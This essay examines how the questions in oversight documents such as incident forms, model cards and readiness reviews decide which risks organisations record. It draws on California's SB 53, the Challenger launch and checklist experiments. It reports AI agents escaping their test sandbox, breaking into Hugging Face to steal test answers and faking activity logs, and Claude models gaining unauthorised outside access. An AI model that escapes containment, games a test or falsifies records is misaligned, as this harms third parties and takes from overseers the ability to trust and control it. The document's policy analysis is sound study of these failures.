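# How Institutional Questioning Habits Determine Which AI Risks Get Noticed

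## Oversight documents as sets of questions

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) look for danger mostly by filling in documents. A company completes a form before it releases a model, an auditor works through a list of required measurements, and a government department revises its table of risks once a year. Each document is in effect a set of oversight questions, which are questions about a system's safety that somebody in the organisation has to answer. Which failure modes (ways a system can go wrong) an organisation finds depends at least partly on these questions, though how much is open to dispute.

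California's form for reporting AI accidents is a good first example because it is short and a real event tested it within a year. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, created the form. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four required fields: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of its model. Developers and members of the public can file the form through a portal on the state emergency office's page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

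The second field does most of the work. The law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
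- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated computing environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the California Assembly, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

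Nobody was physically injured and the monetary harm was limited, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through each part of the fourth. The exception for tests probably does not apply, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and not for deception. It was unclear from the facts public in July, when Arnold and Llerena wrote, whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The research nonprofit METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This makes deception much easier to argue. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" looks hardest to establish. In August a state official told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local also reported. The fourth field, on internal use,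 fits the breach exactly, but a developer reaches it only after having something to enter in the second.

Arnold and Llerena's deeper complaint is that a developer has to know whether an incident involved deception and raised catastrophic risk before it owes the state a report, when the point of a report is to help people find that out. The emergency office replied, through a spokesperson quoted by Mission Local, that the law was never meant to make every AI company's cybersecurity incidents reportable. That is a fair reason to have some threshold, since an office that receives every report will read very few of them, but it doesn't justify this particular threshold.

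### Five kinds of document

An incident form comes into play after something has gone wrong. Most of the questioning beforehand happens through five other kinds of document.

| Document | What it is | Who fills it in | Who reads it | What hangs on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | A list of identified risks, usually with a likelihood, a severity and an owner for each | Risk staff, using returns from departments | Senior managers, boards, ministers | Where money and preparation go |
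| Model card | A short structured document on an AI model's uses, tests and limits; the long versions for the most advanced models are system cards | The model's developer | Prospective users, researchers, regulators | Whether to use the model, and for what |
| Audit template | A fixed list of measurements or checks that an auditor must report | An auditor, usually with the client's data | Regulators, buyers, people the system affects | Whether the client has met its legal or contractual duty |
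| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The system's developer or operator, often with contractors | A regulator or a senior official who signs it off | Whether the system may enter or stay in service |
| Frontier safety framework | A developer's published policy on which severe risks it checks for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches them | The developer's safety staff and executives | The same executives, then governments and the public | Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards |

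Few oversight documents contain written questions, but anyone filling in the "likelihood" column of a risk register is answering one about how probable an event is over the next year, or the next five. A safety case differs because its author chooses the claims. The questions come from a standard or a sceptical reviewer, and mostly amount to "why should anybody believe this step?"

SB 53 makes two of the five compulsory for some developers. A developer of "frontier" models (the law's term for the most advanced ones) with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and a model card or system card can serve as the report. Large developers must include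 summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The others must include only a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of those seven items concerns failures, so a developer below the revenue threshold could answer all of them truthfully about a dangerous model.

### What a question does to the possibilities

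Philosophers and linguists have a theory of questions that gives an exact sense to the idea that a form "cannot record" something. Groenendijk and Stokhof begin *Questions* by separating the use of "question" to mean a type of sentence from its other uses. For forms, a question's content matters more than the type of sentence. Someone who fills in a box labelled "Known limitations" is answering a question, even though the label isn't an interrogative.

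The philosopher Charles Hamblin treated a question as a choice among the propositions that count as its answers, an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out alongside its rivals. Hamblin left it vague which replies count, such as whether "I don't know" is an answer to "Who is coming to dinner?" In 1984, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof made the idea more precise by matching each way the world might be with the answer that would be both true and complete. Any two different complete answers exclude each other, and together they cover every possibility, so the question divides the possibilities into cells that do not overlap, a division mathematicians call a partition. Two possibilities in the same cell differ only in ways the question ignores, and later theorists called this relation indifference.

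A question also carries presuppositions, which are statements that must be true for it to have a true answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that there was a meeting, and the reply "the meeting did not take place" corrects the question rather than answering it. Printed forms rarely leave room for such corrections. Suppose a form has yes and no boxes beside "Did the safety review before launch find any serious faults?", and no review took place. A hurried manager ticks "no", which is true in the sense that no review found serious faults, and the reader wrongly concludes that a review took place.

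Oversight documents contain many conditional questions, such as "If the model crossed the danger threshold, did the team apply the extra safeguards?", and these cause a related difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such questions as a known weak point of the partition theory, because denying the "if" part removes the issue without settling it in the way the questioner intended. Oversight documents record that denial as "not applicable", and a reader who sees only that entry cannot tell whether the model stayed under the threshold or nobody measured it.

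For example, a hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and its purchasing form has five yes/no questions. Did an outside team test the product? Does it get at least 95% of a standard set of medical questions right? Does it encrypt patient records? Does it refuse to write prescriptions? Can a nurse switch it off? These questions create 2⁵ = 32 cells, one for each pattern of answers. Two products, A and B, both get the answers yes, yes, yes, no, yes, so they fall in the same cell. They differ only in that B garbles doses when a patient writes in Portuguese.

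Products A and B have the same pattern of answers on the form, so any rule that decides from the pattern alone must treat them identically. Unless the hospital uses information from outside the form, it will approve both or reject both, even if it hires better reviewers, weights the answers differently or holds longer meetings.

If 20 independent yes/no properties of such a product matter to patients, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible kinds of product. Five questions about five of those properties leave 32,768 kinds in each cell, and a sixth question halves that. The problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because most of those combinations will never turn up in a real product. The choice of questions also matters more than their number, since one question about doses in other languages would separate A from B at once.

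A catch-all (an "other" field or branch for whatever the list leaves out) with a free-text box lets people record any answer. Whether they use it is an empirical question, and experiments have found that people easily overlook branches missing from a list.

### How a risk drops out

The simplest way for an organisation to miss an AI failure is to have no category for it. For example, a housing association might log problems with its tenant chatbot under "data breach", "offensive language" and "outage". If the chatbot starts giving tenants the wrong dates for eviction hearings, the clerk who hears about it has no category to record it under. This failure is a blind spot, meaning a failure mode that the organisation's question set (all the oversight questions in one document or procedure) gives it no way to record.

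Sometimes an oversight document includes the relevant category, but a scope limit excludes the system. For example, a bank might review every AI model that talks to customers, but not the one its staff use to draft loan refusals. Similarly, SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points to risks outside such rules. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

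A procedure can also miss a risk if the event that triggers its questions comes too late. A software firm might review each model thoroughly in the week before public release, after its engineers have already been giving the model their passwords for four months. California similarly requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to third parties. The law partly addresses this gap by also requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

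Problems with proxy measures are harder to notice because the answers look good. A proxy measure is something countable that stands in for the harm that matters. For example, a benefits office might judge its chatbot by the number of complaints. Complaints could fall by a third because the chatbot has been wrongly telling people that they have no right to appeal.

Finally, a true and complete written answer can still have no effect if nobody has to read it or take it into account. Suppose a school district scores AI tutoring products on nine criteria and adds a tenth box for "other concerns", where a teacher writes that one product marks correct proofs wrong. The box carries no points and no official has to read it, so the product wins the contract. California's form has a milder version of this problem. The emergency office "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review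 reports from the public.

### Noticed and recorded

The teacher in the last example had noticed the problem, which takes only one person. Here, an organisation has recorded a risk when it appears somewhere that obliges a particular person to respond, such as a register entry with an owner or a test result that blocks a release. People notice a great deal that their organisations never record, and sociologists have studied that gap since the 1970s. The reverse also happens when staff copy last year's entry into this year's register without thinking about it.

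OpenAI's breach belongs somewhere in this gap, though it is hard to say where. According to Mission Local, the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, before the July attack. How OpenAI handled that observation is not public. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, investigated with the company's permission, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated and remedied the failure. The inquiry therefore had its own scope limits, which excluded what one would most like to know about OpenAI's response.

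### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that questions shape what organisations find has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, questions influence what an organisation records, so changing their wording, scope or timing while holding everything else steady makes some failure modes more likely to be recorded and others less likely. In the strong form, questions determine what an organisation records, so it records every failure mode that matches a question and no others, whatever its staff have seen. One well-documented exception is enough to damage the strong form, but testing the weak form requires comparing what is recorded under different questions.

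The breach allows a rough comparison between the EU and California. The European Commission published its own template for reporting serious incidents in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, which fell below California's reporting threshold. This difference fits the weak thesis, although OpenAI may have notified the EU by choice.

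The strong thesis does not fit this case well, because California acted on the breach even though its form did not capture it. The Assembly held its hearing in August. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November, blaming a lack of safeguards. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. A defender of the strong thesis could reply that the breach had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which had its own security team and went public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did. Had the models damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the form might well have determined whether California noticed the breach.

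Later events at Anthropic, a rival developer, are better evidence for the weak form. According to the Assembly's background paper, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The intrusions came to light when someone went back and asked about them. But a competitor's disclosure prompted the review, rather than a question on a form, which counts against the view that an organisation's standing questions determine what it finds.

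A rival explanation is that commercial pressure may have shaped the questions themselves. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. OpenAI's leaders had opposed it, and SB 53 was the compromise. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, though he was running for Congress at the time and no one can now check the claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, which makes the early choices about what companies must report unusually important. If commercial pressure helped to set those choices, it took effect through the form's wording, and better wording would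 last only as long as the state could resist further pressure.

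## The Challenger launch and the sociology of missed warnings

Questions and commercial pressure also both affected the decision to launch the American space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which researchers have studied for decades. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Workers assembled each booster from steel segments at the launch site, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments. The forecast joint temperature that morning was 31°F, just below freezing and 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

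The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters for NASA, argued against going ahead. The main record of what happened is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

### What the readiness review required

Before each launch, NASA held a flight readiness review with four levels. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's field centres then reviewed those parts, with the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama responsible for the boosters. The manager of the shuttle programme conducted the third review, and senior officials at headquarters conducted the last.

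NASA's policy manuals set four objectives for shuttle project reviews. Reviewers had to have enough information to judge readiness independently, go over anomalies from previous flights, address every open problem and constraint that needed to be resolved, and establish how this vehicle differed from earlier ones. The O-rings should have come up at least twice, because hot gas had damaged them on many flights and, in July 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had placed a "launch constraint" on them. Under NASA's definition, a constraint stood until somebody resolved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight.

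The several inches of paper from Challenger's readiness reviews do not mention the O-ring problem. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log used to report anomalies to the programme manager. Mulloy had waived the launch constraint for six flights in a row, and the officials above Marshall did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in Marshall's tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission that he did it "because I was asked to". Marshall wanted to clear entries that had been open for more than six months. Mulloy testified that he refused the request, but the staff who ran the system marked the problem closed five days before the launch. It therefore did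 not appear when reviewers checked for open problems.

On launch morning, a crew inspecting the pad for ice measured the boosters' surface temperatures with an infrared thermometer. The readings were about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster, which later failed. The crew did not report these readings because NASA had no launch criterion for surface temperature.

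### Having to prove the launch unsafe

Thiokol's engineers learned of the cold forecast on the afternoon of 27 January, and by 8:45 that evening they were presenting their case to Marshall by telephone. Ignition bent each joint slightly open, so an O-ring had a fraction of a second to move with the metal and keep the gap sealed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber is harder and responds more slowly. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature on any previous flight.

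Mulloy objected that there was no launch criterion for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch. He also had results from two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the company's objections. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Its senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

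Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company couldn't prove "absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly described the same reversal.

If a contractor has to show that a booster is ready, uncertainty stops the launch, but if it has to show that the booster will fail, uncertainty lets the launch go ahead. In their private discussion, Thiokol's managers did find some reassurance in tests where an O-ring still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. But they had no new evidence about the cold, and the recommendation they sent to NASA called the temperature data inconclusive. Similarly, California's rules for AI incidents require no report when the answer is "we don't know."

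The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers' task had been impossible. Challenger's boosters had six field joints, and five held. An engineer who claimed to have proved that cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. The evidence could support only a probability of failure, and nobody on the call had said how high that probability would have to be to stop the launch.

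### The flights without damage

Boisjoly argued that temperature mattered, citing a January 1985 flight at 53°F that had the worst soot leakage past the O-rings. Somebody on the call replied that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage.

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) compares O-ring damage with launch temperature. *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching sheet by Cherry, reprints the paper's introduction and two versions of the graph, with and without the undamaged flights. With only the damaged flights, the points form a rough U: three damaged O-rings at 53°F, one on each of five warmer flights up to 70°F, and two at 75°F. People had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights gave no information about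 the effect of temperature.

The table below covers the 23 flights before Challenger whose boosters NASA recovered. It divides them at the gap between 63°F and 66°F and counts only damage to field joints.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

The damaged flights alone, four cool and three warm, give no reason to fear the cold. Counting the undamaged flights too shows that all four cool flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between cool and warm was chosen after looking at the data, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

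Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bT

Here p is the probability of heat damage at temperature T, and a and b are constants estimated from the flight data. A negative b means damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. A risk assessment based on these results put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to around 2%.

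The 13% figure requires extending the curve far below the temperature of the coldest flight. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, David Draper found in a 1993 analysis that different models give clearly different predictions at 31°F, but he also rejected the assumption that temperature had no effect. In statistics course notes, Junker (1998) raises another possible cause of the damage. Technicians tested the seals with pressurised air before each flight, and NASA had increased the pressure over time. Higher pressure blew more holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings. All four cool flights came after the increase to 200 pounds per square inch, so pressure could have explained the apparent effect of temperature. But among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, damage occurred on all four cool flights and only two of the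 11 warm ones.

A greater difficulty is deciding which joints to count. The boosters also had O-rings in their nozzle joints, and the Commission's table shows heat damage there on many warm flights. Counting both field and nozzle joints, 10 of the 19 warm flights had damage, as did all four cool flights. If temperature had no effect, all four cool flights would be among the damaged ones about one time in nine, which would persuade few people to cancel a launch. Engineers had good reason to look at field joints separately, since Thiokol had told NASA headquarters in August 1985 that the backup seals in field joints were less reliable than those in nozzle joints. Still, an analyst had to ask specifically about field joints, and about every flight, to get the alarming answer. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried out such an analysis.

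### How warnings become routine

The British sociologist Barry Turner had already developed a theory of such failures. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examined public inquiries into three disasters and found that each had an "incubation period", during which signs of danger accumulated without anyone recognising what they meant. Organisations held rigid beliefs, attended to the wrong problem, dismissed complaints from outsiders and played down emerging dangers. Turner called the result a failure of foresight, and later extended his analysis to 84 British accident reports.

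Organisations need a shared view of what to leave out, but Turner also saw a danger in it. *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* (Howd, 2018) quotes Turner as saying that organisations coordinate by getting decision-makers to agree to "all neglect the same kind of consideration". A standard form does this deliberately. It saves reviewers from having to think about everything, but it also gives them all the same blind spots.

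The Challenger disaster had a long incubation period. In 1977, a pressure test showed that the booster joint opened, though its designers had calculated that it would close. Marshall engineers called for changes in memos in 1978 and 1979, and in the second they described Thiokol's position on the design as "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to the memos. But Turner's account fits only partly, because people at NASA and Thiokol did notice the danger and wrote about it repeatedly.

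In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept as normal something it first saw as a departure from what should happen. In Vaughan's account of the boosters, engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew safely, which made it easier to accept the risk the next time.

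The O-ring measurements show this happening. The designers had expected no erosion, but in 1981 hot gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. After further damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so managers approved the next flight with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a nozzle O-ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, attributed the failure to a leak test at too low a pressure, and let flights continue with a higher test pressure. At each review, managers asked whether the latest damage fell within previous experience, which grew with every flight they accepted, or whether somebody could explain why it didn't.

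Vaughan concluded that the managers reached their decision largely by following NASA's rules. This suggests that enforcing procedures more strictly may not be enough to prevent disasters.

Vaughan's other main idea, "structural secrecy", is that specialisation and hierarchy keep information from people who need it, even when nobody intends to hide it. In February 1985, for example, Marshall received an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage that identified low temperature as a concern. Headquarters later received a single page on the subject, which did not mention temperature.

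A phone call the night before the launch is even better evidence that oversight questions affect what people report. At about 11:30 p.m., shortly after the argument with Thiokol, Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. The launch criteria required them to discuss rough weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, and Mulloy warned that NASA might lose some parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings. He told the Rogers Commission that the O-ring issue should be handled at his own level and that no launch criterion had been violated.

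Two other writers have described how safety paperwork can reassure people without making anything safer. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work, and can become rituals that comfort people. Closing the O-ring entry while the joint remained unrepaired is a small example. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for events, such as enormous oil spills, that organisations had little experience of and no realistic way to control. He called these plans "fantasy documents" because their main use was to persuade others that the organisation could cope. A later inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft made a related criticism of the aircraft's safety case.

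### What accident investigators look for

Investigators also work from set questions. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), by Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel, compares eight accident investigation manuals by their accident models (assumptions about how causes combine to produce an accident), the factors they cover and the activities they prescribe. All eight use what the paper calls complex linear models, in which causes lead to an accident through sequences of events. The manuals generally cover people, technology, organisation and information.

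They concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of the model, and that organisations then typically fix those specific causes. An investigator who follows a chain of events backwards will tend to find a broken link, and may not notice when an accident arose because several parts that were working normally interacted badly.

This is plausible, but a comparison of manuals is limited evidence for it. All eight manuals used the same general type of model, so the comparison cannot show that a different type would have led investigators to different causes. A stronger test would give investigators the same accident file and different manuals. *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix*, a 2010 follow-up, also qualifies the second half of the argument, since investigators' recommendations depend partly on considerations other than causes.

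### Listed, and launched anyway

Challenger shows that putting a risk on a list is not enough. NASA's Critical Items List had included the booster joint since 1980. In December 1982 Marshall moved it to "Criticality 1", the category for parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The entry gave the effect of a leak as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew".

The entry also had a section for reasons to keep using the part, called "Rationale for Retention". A Thiokol engineer filled it in, citing successful tests and the record of an earlier rocket. In March 1983, less than a week before the next flight, NASA waived its requirement for a backup. Managers still believed that the second O-ring would usually work, and several documents kept the old classification. The list also did not show clearly which of its many items were most urgent. In May 1987, more than a year after the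 accident, NASA presented a method for ranking them, which the National Academies reviewed.

Boisjoly's case is also hard to reconcile with the strong thesis that questions determine what an organisation records. In July 1985, without any form prompting him, he sent Thiokol's vice president a memo warning that a field-joint failure could cause "loss of human life" and asking for a dedicated team. The company responded by setting up a task force the following month, but this response was inadequate.

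Schedule pressure, as well as the questions officials asked, helps explain why the launch went ahead. Mulloy acknowledged that he may have asked whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. Two officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, although the official who signed it denied this. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, but Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him.

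But the same organisation had called off the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, even though the schedule mattered that day as well. This suggests that pressure has more effect where no rule requires a delay. The suggestion is tentative, because rough seas in the recovery area also exceeded a launch criterion, and Aldrich decided to proceed. That criterion was only advisory, so managers had to discuss it but did not have to obey it.

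Hierarchy also mattered. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, had chosen not to report them to his superiors. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had had the information about temperature. He may be right, but he said this after seven people had died, and hindsight may have influenced his answer.

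That is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups different endings. Each group tended to rate its ending as more likely, even when asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. NASA's own history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, summarises the Rogers Commission as finding that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the danger. The evidence that they knew is strong, but it is much harder to judge fairly, after the explosion, what they should have known.

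Hindsight can also protect a favoured theory. The safety researchers Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents have contradicted people's models of safety, but that people later explained them as fitting an existing model. The idea that questions shape what organisations find can be abused in the same way. After any disaster, one can think of a question that would have exposed the cause and blame the organisation for not asking it.

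Choosing cases by their outcome makes this worse. On 12 January 1986, 16 days before Challenger, another shuttle launched with its joints at 58°F. Its O-rings were damaged, but it returned safely, so no presidential commission listed the questions its reviewers had failed to ask. A study of disasters alone repeats the mistake the managers made on the telephone, because it leaves out the flights where nothing went wrong. It can't show whether the neglected question about joint temperature was unusual or whether every successful launch had a dozen like it. Challenger shows in detail how questions can affect a decision, but estimating how much they usually matter requires comparing people who are given different questions about the same problem.

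## Experiments on checklists, fault trees and pre-filled forms

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which tested how removing part of a fault tree changes people's estimates. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a single failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers draw them for nuclear reactors, but the one in this experiment was about a car that wouldn't start.

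### The missing branches

The full fault tree for a car that won't start had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw "pruned" trees with three of the six main branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. The instructions included a warning that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, including those of a repeat with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

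| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, tree without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, tree without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, tree without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

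The last column is the total share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". The two columns would match if pruning the tree had made no difference, but students moved most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but their figures show the mechanics doing a little better. Mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", and so overlooked more than half of it, while students with the same pruned tree moved about 16%. The groups of mechanics were tiny, so the difference may be chance, but it is at least plausible that experience helps people remember what a diagram leaves out.

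The "should" figures come from other people's guesses, not repair records. The experiment therefore shows that estimates depend on the list, but it does not show which estimates were more accurate.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of every kind were less likely. If this holds for AI, a short list of risks could hide particular failure modes and also make the whole system look safer. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. Whoever draws up the categories can therefore change how serious a risk looks without adding any information about it.

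The students may reasonably have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included all the important causes, in which case "all other problems" should be small. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they called credibility, against two others. Under the availability explanation, people judge a cause likely when examples come to mind easily, and a missing branch brings no examples to mind. Under the ambiguity explanation, people can file a cause under more than one branch, so a bad electrical connection that belongs under "ignition" might end up under "battery".

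Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story made the fault tree. They also observed separately which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability, or how easily causes came to mind, was a broad threat to the estimates. Ambiguity about where causes belonged made the problem worse where the tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect, although people had clear expectations about what a believable tree looks like.

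If people overlook failures missing from an oversight form because they trust the form too much, a printed warning that the list is incomplete might help them use the catch-all box. But if they simply don't think of those failures, the warning gives them nothing to write there.

### Auditors looking for fraud

Many of the experiments most similar to AI oversight come from accounting, because auditors also use standard forms to look for problems that somebody may be hiding. In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989), Karen Pincus gave auditors case material from companies with and without fraud. Some had to complete a questionnaire on "red flags" (warning signs of fraud), and others worked without one. The questionnaire users considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. But they were less likely to identify the fraud correctly,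 and the questionnaire made no difference in the case without fraud.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. Some used a standard risk checklist and others had none. Separately, some received a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of tests, while the rest designed their own. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective tests, measured against a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved, and were no more willing to ask fraud specialists for help.

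A lower risk rating on a single fraudulent case could mean that checklists make people worse at telling fraud from honesty, or only that checklists make them less worried about every case. Pincus's second case is some evidence against the latter, since the questionnaire did not change the auditors' performance there. Asare and Wright also found that auditors who rated the risk higher wanted to consult specialists more but did not plan better tests, which suggests that recognising a danger and knowing how to look for it are separate skills.

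One likely reason that thinking about more warning signs makes people worse at spotting fraud is dilution, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the effect of relevant information. Suppose an auditor finds two alarming signs and ticks "no" beside 30 others. Those 30 answers may have little bearing on whether the two signs point to fraud, but they feel like evidence of honesty. Wood tested this with senior auditors in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. Those using a decision aid lowered their fraud ratings more in response to irrelevant information than those working without one.

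### Passing one test and relaxing about another

The forms in the fraud studies were about fraud, but *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) tested whether a checklist on one subject could affect judgments on another. The participants were 55 auditors from two Dutch offices of a Big Four accounting firm.

Each auditor read two cases about an invented company. In one, the company accounted for a loss on a patent in a way that lowered its current profits and would give it a reserve to draw on later. In the other, it counted revenue from a construction contract in a way that raised its current profits. Both methods were aggressive, but neither clearly broke the accounting standards. The auditors rated how acceptable each method was on an 11-point scale.

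About half of the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist, with 14 items for the patent and 11 for the contract. The items covered only whether the company had disclosed certain facts, and it had disclosed all the relevant ones. The items had no bearing on whether the method itself was acceptable. Checklist users nevertheless rated the patent method 6.22 on average and the contract method 5.78, while the other auditors' average was 4.21 for both.

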